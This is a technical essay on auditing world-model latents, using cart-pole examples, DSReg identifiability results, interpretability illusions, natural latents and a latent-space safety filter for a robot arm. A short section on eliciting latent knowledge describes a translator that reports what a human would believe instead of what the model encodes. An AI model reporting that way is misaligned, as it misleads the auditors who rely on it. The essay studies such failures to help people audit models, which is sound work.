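Structural Diversity is the assumption that no two variables have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. Moving the cart changes the pixels of the cart and the pole, while leaning the pole changes only the pole's pixels, so the two footprints differ. The assumption also allows a lamp that lights the whole scene, whose footprint contains all the others. Earlier theories of this kind excluded such nested footprints.

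The second assumption is that effects don't cancel. For any one pixel, no fixed combination of the variables that affect it has zero effect in every state. Zheng and colleagues prove that if both assumptions hold and the latent is a rotation of the true variables, rotating it to have the fewest nonzero effects on pixels recovers each variable separately. The order and signs of the coordinates remain unknown.

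The earlier toy image shows why the second assumption is needed. Its first pixel equals $p$ and its second equals $p+\theta$, so three of the four possible effects of the coordinates on the pixels are nonzero. Rotating the latent by 45 degrees gives $u = (p+\theta)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (p-\theta)/\sqrt2$. The first pixel now depends on both coordinates, while the second equals $\sqrt2\,u$ and depends only on $u$. Three effects are again nonzero, so counting them can't distinguish the true axes from the mixed ones.

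A real image of a pole is less symmetrical. For a pixel at height $y$ above the hinge, a small change in the lean has $y/\cos^2\theta$ times the effect of a small change in the cart's position. This ratio varies with the angle, so no fixed combination of the two changes cancels at every angle. But if a controller keeps the pole within 5 degrees of upright, the ratio varies by less than 1 percent at any one pixel, and the method would have to rely mostly on how the ratio differs between pixels at different heights.

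#### How the method works in practice

DSReg needs no labels and can start from a finished encoder. It rescales the latents to equal variances, chooses a set of reference frames and finds the frames with the most similar latents to each one. From each group it estimates a matrix $B_a$ of the effects of the latent coordinates on the observation. It then finds the rotation $R$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m} \|B_aR^{\top}\|_1,$$

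the average sum of the absolute effects over the $m$ reference frames. This sum replaces the count of nonzero effects because gradient descent can't minimise a count.

Using the sum of absolute effects instead of an exact count can change which axes the method chooses. In the toy image, the absolute effects add up to 3 on the true axes and 2.83 on the mixed ones, so the method would choose the mixed axes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two criteria can disagree. In their tests, an exact count recovered the variables at least as well as the sum did.

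In the main synthetic test, the variables had nested footprints and the encoders were trained from scratch. DSReg recovered the individual variables almost perfectly at every latent size tested, while the latents before the rotation remained mixed. PCA and two other standard methods for choosing axes failed on the same latents because they use only the latents and not the images. When two variables had identical footprints, DSReg could not separate them but still isolated the pair from everything else, as the theory predicts.

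On rendered scenes, DSReg did about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. In one test with eight true variables, their scores stayed within 0.001 of each other as the latent grew from 8 to 32 coordinates. On dSprites, the encoder only partly met the linear identifiability requirement, which limited recovery, although DSReg still did better than β-VAE and β-TCVAE. DSReg also improved results on all six tests of practical use, including editing one property of an image and controlling a system through a few coordinates. The main version of those six tests started from the true variables multiplied by a random rotation, so it shows the value of good axes once the hard part, recovering the variables up to a rotation, is solved.

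Zheng and colleagues say their clearest limitation is scope, because all their data are simulated or rendered and they haven't tried the method on a physical robot. Raw pixels may also violate Structural Diversity more often than the cart and pole example suggests. A variable's footprint includes every pixel it can affect in any state. If a ball can roll anywhere on a table, its horizontal and vertical positions each affect every pixel of the table in some state, so their footprints are identical. The method would then need other observed values, such as features computed from the image, for which the two positions have different footprints.

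### The cart-pole against the assumptions

The cart-pole violates most of the first theorem's assumptions. Its variables affect one another instead of changing independently. A swing-up episode isn't stationary, since the pole starts out hanging and ends upright. The angle lies on a circle, and the cart can't leave its rail. A single image doesn't show the velocities.

The extension to curved surfaces doesn't cover the cart-pole either. The cart's position and the pole's angle together form a cylinder, and the conditions require the position to be Gaussian and the angle uniform. If the position has the same variance as the sine and cosine coordinates of the angle, it loses its correlation twice as fast as they do, so the cylinder can't meet the requirements of equal variance and equal speed at the same time. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee recovery for the cart-pole, though recovery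 may still be possible.

Oscillation causes a more serious problem for the plain alignment loss. For example, a hanging pole might swing gently without friction, with each swing lasting 50 frames. If all phases of the swing are equally likely, the angle has a correlation of 0.992 from one frame to the next, which gives a loss of 0.016. The energy stays constant, as in the earlier pendulum example, so a coordinate that records only the energy has a loss of zero, and training would select it over the angle.

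LeWM's predictor removes that preference because it can learn how the angle changes from frame to frame, but it also removes the penalty on nonlinear latents. In a simulator without noise, a flexible enough predictor can reach zero error even if the encoder distorts the state, as long as the distortion is invertible. SIGReg rules out some of these distortions, but not those that leave a Gaussian unchanged, such as the spiral. The test in which a predictor made no difference used the theorem's own noisy process, so it doesn't show what happens without noise.

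DSReg can't repair these failures because it only rotates the latent, and a rotation can't undo a curved distortion of the true state or restore a missing velocity.

Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting training data with exploration that resembles a random walk in every direction, which would bring the data closer to their assumptions. Such exploration is easier for Reacher, where each motor turns a joint, than for the cart-pole, where the only action is a push on the cart. Random pushes would leave the pole hanging most of the time, so the encoder would be trained on few examples of the upright pole that the controller has to balance.

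## What an audit of a compressed latent can establish

Suppose an inspector fits a four-number summary to a cart-pole model and finds that the numbers follow the cart and the pole. To conclude that the model's picture of the world is right, the inspector also needs four premises:

1. The latent keeps everything that matters.
2. The summary stays accurate in situations unlike the recordings behind it.
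3. The model acts only through what the summary describes.
4. The inspector's concepts match the variables in the latent.

Each of the four premises can fail while the plot still looks right. The summary may omit the pole's angular velocity, or lose track of the pole once it falls. The controller may act on a memory that the summary leaves out, and a coordinate labelled "lean" may follow the pole's shadow instead. The conclusion is also less certain than any single premise. An auditor who is 90 percent sure of each premise may be only 60 percent sure of all four, because in the worst case the four 10 percent risks add up. Even if all four hold, the conclusion covers only how the model represents the present. The model's forecasts need a separate test, such as latent rollout consistency.

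### What compression leaves out

A latent can lose details that matter. Ha and Schmidhuber's VAE, for example, reproduced wall bricks but lost road tiles. They argue that unsupervised learning can't avoid this because it has no information about the task. Zenke Lab's *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) raises a similar objection to standard Dreamer agents, in which image reconstruction can favour visually rich details that are irrelevant to the task.

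Removing the image decoder doesn't fully answer the objection, because a network's activations can have a similar bias. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that answered two yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs. One answer followed a linear rule and the other a highly nonlinear one. The network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs, and its final layer computed both answers in the same way. But in the layer before that, the linear answer accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the nonlinear answer for about 5 percent.

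A summary fitted to those activations could easily lose the hard answer. Suppose the total variance is 1, with 0.5 along a direction for the easy answer and 0.05 along another for the hard one. A linear VAE with a threshold of 0.1 would store 0.80 nats about the easy answer and nothing about the hard one, although the network needs both equally. For the cart-pole, an easy feature would be which side of the rail the cart is on. Whether a push can still keep the pole from falling is harder, since it depends on a nonlinear combination of angle and velocity.

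Lampinen and colleagues trace the bias partly to the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and those features then account for more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another, which spreads the variance over more directions. Features that are rare in the data also tend to have less variance, which is a problem for anyone auditing a model for rare accidents.

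The same bias affects comparisons between models. A common method checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. An auditor who approves a new version of a world model because its latents resemble the old version's could therefore miss a change in the harder computations. The main experiments used small artificial tasks, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

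#### Weighting the loss

Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training the latent with reward prediction so that it encodes what matters. Such a latent can still omit information an auditor needs, because the reward may not depend on the quantities that make an action dangerous, such as the cart's distance from the end of the rail.

Designers can also change the target without using rewards. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares three versions of Dreamer. DreamerV3 reconstructs the current image, NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's output for the next image, and R2-Dreamer matches a linear projection of the latent to the encoder's output for the current image. Zenke Lab's Dreamer-CDP also predicts compact internal representations instead of pixels, and the lab reports that it closes the performance gap between earlier reconstruction-free agents and standard ones. The designs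 that don't reconstruct images remove the direct incentive to store bricks. But a good score doesn't show that the latent kept everything important, and the inspector loses the decoded images that revealed the missing road tiles.

A latent's contents can also change after the audit. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, the world model first learns without influence from task rewards, but the reward updates it when the agent adapts to a task from a small amount of new experience. An audit of the original latent may not apply to the adapted one, so the auditor should repeat the audit after adaptation.

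#### Inspecting the residual

For a fitted latent, the inspector can examine what the summary left out by computing the residual $r = v - \hat v$, the difference between the activations and their reconstruction. If a probe can read the pole's angular velocity from the residual but not from the summary, the summary has dropped that information.

To catch quantities that nobody thought to probe for, the inspector can rank the directions in the residual by their effect on the model's output. For a small residual,

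$$F(v) - F(\hat v) \approx J\,r,$$

where $F$ is the forecast or the action and $J$ is the matrix of its sensitivities to each activation. Suppose the residual contains wall texture with variance 0.5 and the pole's lean with variance 0.04. One unit of texture shifts the forecast by 0.1 and one unit of lean shifts it by 10. The squared errors are then $0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005$ for the texture and $0.04 \times 10^2 = 4$ for the lean. The lean has less than a tenth of the texture's variance but causes 800 times the error, so the ranking puts it at the top.

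The residual contains only what the model kept and the summary dropped. If the encoder itself lost the road tiles, they are missing from the activations and therefore from the residual. To find such a loss, the inspector has to compare the model's decoded images with the real ones, or test whether two situations that require different actions produce the same latent.

### Summaries that fail on new data

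A summary can be accurate on every recording the inspector has and still misrepresent the model on other inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small transformers that learned to close brackets. The training sentences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network had to find the matching opening bracket at least 10 positions earlier.

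Attention in a transformer compares a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each earlier position (the keys). Friedman and colleagues recorded these vectors on 1,000 training sequences and found the directions in which they varied most. They then replaced the vectors in the network's second layer with their projections onto the first few of these directions and compared the simplified network with the original.

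With only four directions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100 percent of the time on sentences whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified network also failed on some sentences nested 11 and 12 deep that the original handled correctly. Anyone who judged the original by the simplified network would therefore have underestimated its accuracy on both kinds of sentences.

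A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the network attend only to the position with the highest score, which requires no data. The simplified network matched the original on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on sentences nested more deeply than in training. This error is more dangerous for an audit, because the simplified network would pass cases in which the real one fails. The result also shows that matching the original on one kind of new data doesn't guarantee matching it on another.

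The gap also appeared in a more practical task, predicting the next character in Java code. Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers on this task, then simplified one attention component at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference, perhaps because programmers leave other clues to which bracket comes next. The gap was largest when they simplified a component that seems to copy words from earlier in the program. On repeated words, the simplified network agreed with the original 75 percent of the time on Java and as little as 61 percent on the other languages.

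#### Two possible causes

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that the recordings used to fit the summary may lack the relevant cases. If a skilled controller keeps the pole within 5 degrees of upright, the cosine of the angle stays between 0.996 and 1, so a summary fitted to those recordings can treat it as constant. When the pole falls to 60 degrees, the true cosine is 0.5, but the summary still implies a value near 1. Adding falls to the recordings would fix this.

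The recordings may instead contain the relevant feature, but with too little variance for the summary to keep it. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help then, and the inspector would need more coordinates or a loss that weights effects on the output. This explanation rests on the same research into feature biases that *Representation biases* describes, and Lampinen co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

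These experiments simplified language and code models, and none used a VAE as the summary. The closest recent evidence from world models comes from Yao and colleagues, who studied corrections rather than summaries. They fitted ten kinds of editor, each a rule for correcting a world model's activations, and found that gains on validation data often disappeared on unseen test data. Several of the editors worked in a small number of directions, as summaries do. But for the cart-pole, the researchers had only 18 episodes for fitting and 6 for validation, so the failures may be partly due to a shortage of data.

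#### Testing outside the recordings

An inspector can fit the summary on ordinary episodes and test it on episodes that differ in a known way, such as falls, a longer pole or a new camera angle. If the summary passes 48 out of 48 independent test episodes, its failure rate is below about 6 percent with 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 episodes, all passed. These figures apply only to the kinds of situations tested, so testing with a red pole, however many times, doesn't limit the failure rate with a blue one.

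The inspector can also monitor the residual while the system runs. In the cosine example, the residual is tiny while the pole is nearly upright and large when it falls, so an alarm set to detect large residuals would go off when the pole falls. The alarm would miss a fault that leaves the activations looking familiar. For example, if someone moves the camera 10 centimetres to the side, the images may still look ordinary even though every cart position in the summary is wrong by 10 centimetres.

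### Routes around the latent

We can learn little about an agent's behaviour from even a complete and accurate description of one vector if the agent also acts on something else. For example, DreamerV3 chooses actions using both the deterministic memory $h_t$ and the stochastic latent $z_t$. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) explains that DreamerV3's decoder also uses both, so a decoded image that shows the cart in the right place does not prove that $z_t$ contains the cart's position.

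*VIGOR* (2026), which studies robustness to visual changes, explains that a disturbance in the image first changes $z_t$, which can change the current action. The model then uses $z_t$ to update its memory, $h_t$, which can affect later actions after the image has returned to normal. If glare on the lens lasts one frame, an inspector who plots only $z_t$ might see a brief jump and a recovery, and miss the error that persists in $h_t$.

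Yao and colleagues traced this route with the single-step edits described earlier. While the model predicted on its own after an edit, they reset one component at a time to the value it would have had without the edit. If the benefit of the edit disappeared, that component had carried it. The lasting effect travelled through the recurrent memory in DreamerV3, through the newest generated image in DIAMOND, and through both in STORM. An inspector can therefore see the main route in DIAMOND by watching its images, but has to examine the memory in DreamerV3.

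Memory can be essential to an agent's success. *μVLA* (2026) tests a robot controller that takes images and instructions and carries a recurrent memory between steps. In one task, the robot must remember a colour and later choose the matching cube. It succeeded 94 percent of the time with its memory and never when the researchers set the memory to zero. The controller isn't a world model, and a memory of all zeros may disrupt it in ways unrelated to the missing colour. A more specific test would insert the memory from an episode with a different colour. If the robot then reached for that colour, the memory must have determined its choice.

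#### A small part can control behaviour

Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, searched for the parts of the agent that store and use memory. Subnetworks with as little as 0.16 percent of the original parameters kept full task performance. An editing method based on these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90 percent of the time on average. An inspector can't tell from either figure alone how much of the behaviour depends on the memory and how much on the stochastic latent. But if so small a part of the network can control behaviour, a summary that captures most of the variance in the activations may still miss that part.

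A fitted latent, like any summary of activations, also describes only the internal state a controller receives, not how the controller turns that state into an action. Suppose two controllers receive the same internal state, but one pushes the cart towards the side the pole leans to and the other pushes it away from that side. At that moment, their activations before the action is computed are identical, so the summary is too. The controllers differ in the weights that turn the state into an action.

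#### Replacing the state and comparing behaviour

The best reply is to substitute the reconstruction for the real activations and let the agent act. The earlier test for fitted latents compared forecasts. For an agent that chooses actions from its internal state, the inspector can also compare the probabilities of its actions, $\pi$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a \mid v)\,\|\,\pi(a \mid \hat v)\big).$$

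Here $v$ must include both the memory and the latent. The inspector should look at the largest divergences as well as the average, since a controller could behave normally for 999 steps and then make a push that topples the pole. Comparing complete episodes also shows whether small errors in action accumulate until the pole falls or the agent corrects them using new images.

To find which part of the state carries a quantity, the inspector has to replace parts together as well as separately. Suppose an agent scores 800 normally, 780 when the inspector replaces only its latent with one from another episode, and 790 when the inspector replaces only its memory. Each test alone suggests that the replaced part hardly matters. If the score drops to 250 when the inspector replaces both, the two parts hold copies of the same information and the agent needs only one of them.

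Partial replacement can also mislead because it pairs a new latent with an old memory. For DreamerV3 on the cart-pole, Yao and colleagues replaced the stochastic part with values computed from the real image but didn't change the memory. The overlap between predicted and true silhouettes rose by only 0.5 percentage points at that step and by an average of 0.9 over the next eight. A learned edit of the same part raised it by 2.6 and 3.2 points, respectively. The accurate values may have improved the forecast less because they didn't fit the uncorrected memory.

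If behaviour survives a full replacement across varied episodes, the summary and its decoder hold enough information for the agent to act as before. The labels on the coordinates may still be wrong, because the agent doesn't use the labels.

### When the inspector's concepts don't fit

Statisticians faced the naming problem long before neural networks. Factor analysis uses a few unobserved factors to explain the correlations among many measurements, such as test scores. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that investigators name these factors and then treat them as real things. On Everitt's account, "verbal ability" is only shorthand for the correlations among certain tests. He thought latent variables could still be useful when a scientist already had a theory and was willing to assume that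 the variables corresponded to its concepts.

Networks can also have categories that nobody thought to label. *Asking without Telling* (2020) trained classifiers on the outputs of two early language models, BERT and ELMo, and made each classifier divide its examples into subclasses that were not defined in advance. Some subclasses matched familiar categories, such as whether a name referred to a person. Others grouped examples differently from the standard labels or added distinctions, such as between large and small numbers. An inspector with probes for only the standard categories would have missed these distinctions.

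A direction found by editing an image can also be hard to name. In one experiment, researchers trained a small and a larger VAE on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They made a shoe taller by adding two white pixels, encoded the original and edited pictures, and took the difference between the latents as the height direction. Moving along this direction made shoes roughly taller in the smaller VAE, but in the larger one it also made them brighter. They tried to remove the brightness change by finding a brightness direction and keeping only the part of the height direction at right angles to it. This failed, partly because the brightness direction depended on how they had brightened the picture.

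The original edit may have contributed to the problem. Two extra white pixels make a shoe taller but also brighten the picture, so the edit didn't isolate the concept the researchers intended. Painting a longer pole into a cart-pole image would raise the same problem, because it adds dark pixels as well as length.

#### Two translators that agree on every test

Training a network to translate latents into human terms also raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose people judge from cart-pole images whether the pole is upright, and an auditor trains a translator to predict their answers from the latent. The translator could learn to report what the latent encodes about the pole, or it could learn to predict what a person looking at the image would answer. If the people are always right in training, both translators have the same training loss.

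The two translators differ when appearances mislead. If someone tapes a photograph of an upright pole over the camera, but the model can still infer from earlier frames that the real pole is falling, the first translator would report a fall and the second would report an upright pole. More ordinary labelled images can't distinguish them. The auditor needs cases that a person would get wrong but whose true answer is known from another source, such as a sensor on the hinge. These cases are hardest to find for the questions on which people most need help.

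#### Conditions for a guaranteed translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation between two sets of concepts must exist. They consider two predictors that assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latents. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

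Mediation, the left-hand condition, requires the latent to account for everything the two observations have in common. Redundancy, the right-hand condition, requires that either observation alone be enough to determine the latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example. It can be measured from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, distant portions provide almost no further information about each other.

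Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent $\Lambda$ is a function of any other latent that satisfies mediation. Every mediating latent must carry the information shared by $X_1$ and $X_2$, and redundancy makes $\Lambda$ part of that information. They also prove that no weaker condition guarantees this. Another predictor might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. A latent guaranteed to be a function of the other predictor's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which makes it redundant.

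If the result's conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left about $\Lambda$ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, in bits. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias. The more common side is usually the same in both batches, with a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. Mediation holds exactly, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side of the first batch. Someone who knew the bias would guess that side wrongly at most 6 percent of the time.

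The cart-pole's state comes close to meeting these conditions. Let $X_1$ be a few frames just before some moment and $X_2$ a few frames just after, and suppose the pushes on the cart are known and there is little noise. Either clip reveals the positions and velocities at that moment, and given the state, the earlier clip adds nothing to a prediction of the later one. Any property that is constant within an episode but differs between episodes, such as the pole's length, would also have to be part of the latent.

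The guarantee is still of limited use in an audit. It holds only if the model assigns the right probabilities to the observations, which is much of what the audit is meant to find out, and the cart-pole models with low latent rollout consistency evidently don't. It also requires the model's latent to mediate, so it doesn't apply if the latent has lost the velocities. Even when the guarantee applies, it shows only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. It also doesn't determine the axes, because the sum and difference of position and angle would satisfy the conditions as well as position and angle do. The recovery theorems limit the possible distortions much more tightly, but they assume far more about the world.

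There is no guarantee for quantities without redundancy. For example, if an obstacle is visible in one frame and then hidden, later frames may contain no trace of it until the robot hits it. A natural latent for those frames would omit the obstacle.

#### Testing a concept for consistency

An inspector can also impose a human concept on a model and check whether its outputs fit. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) did this with transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. The researchers assumed that the model's map had the same intersections as the real one, then used its generated routes to reconstruct the streets between them. Valid routes always produce a map consistent with the real city under this procedure. The routes from a transformer trained on random routes produced streets with impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that ran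 east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers.

The researchers then took correct routes and added random errors at the transformer's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors don't explain the transformer's incoherent map. An inspector could run a similar test on the cart-pole, for instance by checking that the model's positions, velocities and pushes satisfy one set of physical constants. Failing would show that the model doesn't use these concepts as a person would, but passing would be weaker evidence that it does, since different internal variables can produce equally consistent outputs.

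### A safety filter that needs all four premises

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) put these premises to practical use in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, where they built a latent safety filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. Spills are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define with equations. By the time a spill is visible, it is too late to act, so the filter has to detect states from which no action can prevent one.

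People first label images as safe or failed, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give failed latents negative values. The filter then computes a safety value for every latent:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $\hat z'$ is the world model's prediction of the next latent after action $a$. The value is negative if the robot has already failed or if even the best action leads to failure. Before the robot carries out an action, the filter predicts the next latent. If its value is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action it rates safest. Nakamura and colleagues use reinforcement learning to approximate the values, because the latents are far too long for an exact calculation.

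The first test of the filter used a simulated car with only three state variables, so the right answer could be computed exactly. The latent had 544 numbers. The filter's F1 score, which penalizes both rejecting safe states and passing unsafe ones, was 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a filter that used the true state. Despite the similar scores, the latent filter passed only 1.4 percent of the unsafe states, compared with 5 percent for the true-state filter, but it rejected more safe states. When steering the car away from danger, the latent filter succeeded from 240 of 250 starting points and the true-state filter from 246.

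On the real robot, Nakamura and colleagues paired the filter with a controller trained to lift the bag in a way that tended to spill its contents. The controller caused spills in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise less than 3 percent of the time. Three of the 4 spills with the filter were of a single Skittle each. A well-trained controller spilled one Skittle in 15 trials both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

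The filter depends on each premise in a different way:

| Premise | How the filter depends on it |
|---|---|
| The latent keeps what matters | The cameras can't see how the Skittles lie inside the bag, so the latent may lack information about an approaching spill. |
| The summary holds on new data | The values are reliable only where the world model and the classifier generalise. |
| Decisions pass through the latent | The filter meets this by design, since it judges every proposed action by the predicted latent, whatever produced the action. |
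| The concepts match | "Failure" means what people labelled as failure in images, so a spill hidden from the cameras doesn't count. |

In tests on new data, the filter classed some safe states as unsafe and some unsafe states as safe. In one test, Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model on recordings with no right turns. The filter then classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. This error is cautious, but it occurs because the model misrepresents what the car can do.

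The more worrying error was that the filter failed to prevent spills with bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer than the red bag of Skittles it had trained on. For the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't stop it. The filter had trained only with that Skittles bag on a wooden table, but it still prevented spills with green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table.

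Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder, which uses a network pretrained on a very large image collection, gave similar latents to all the bags. The part of the model that predicts motion had learned from only 1,300 recordings of one kind of bag and had no basis for predicting how a stiffer one would move. If they are right, an inspector who looked only at the encoded latents would have seen that the model correctly recognised a bag. Comparing predicted latents with those encoded after the robot moved an M&Ms bag could have exposed the error. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed filter could guarantee only that the robot will try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world", and their working version has no formal guarantee.
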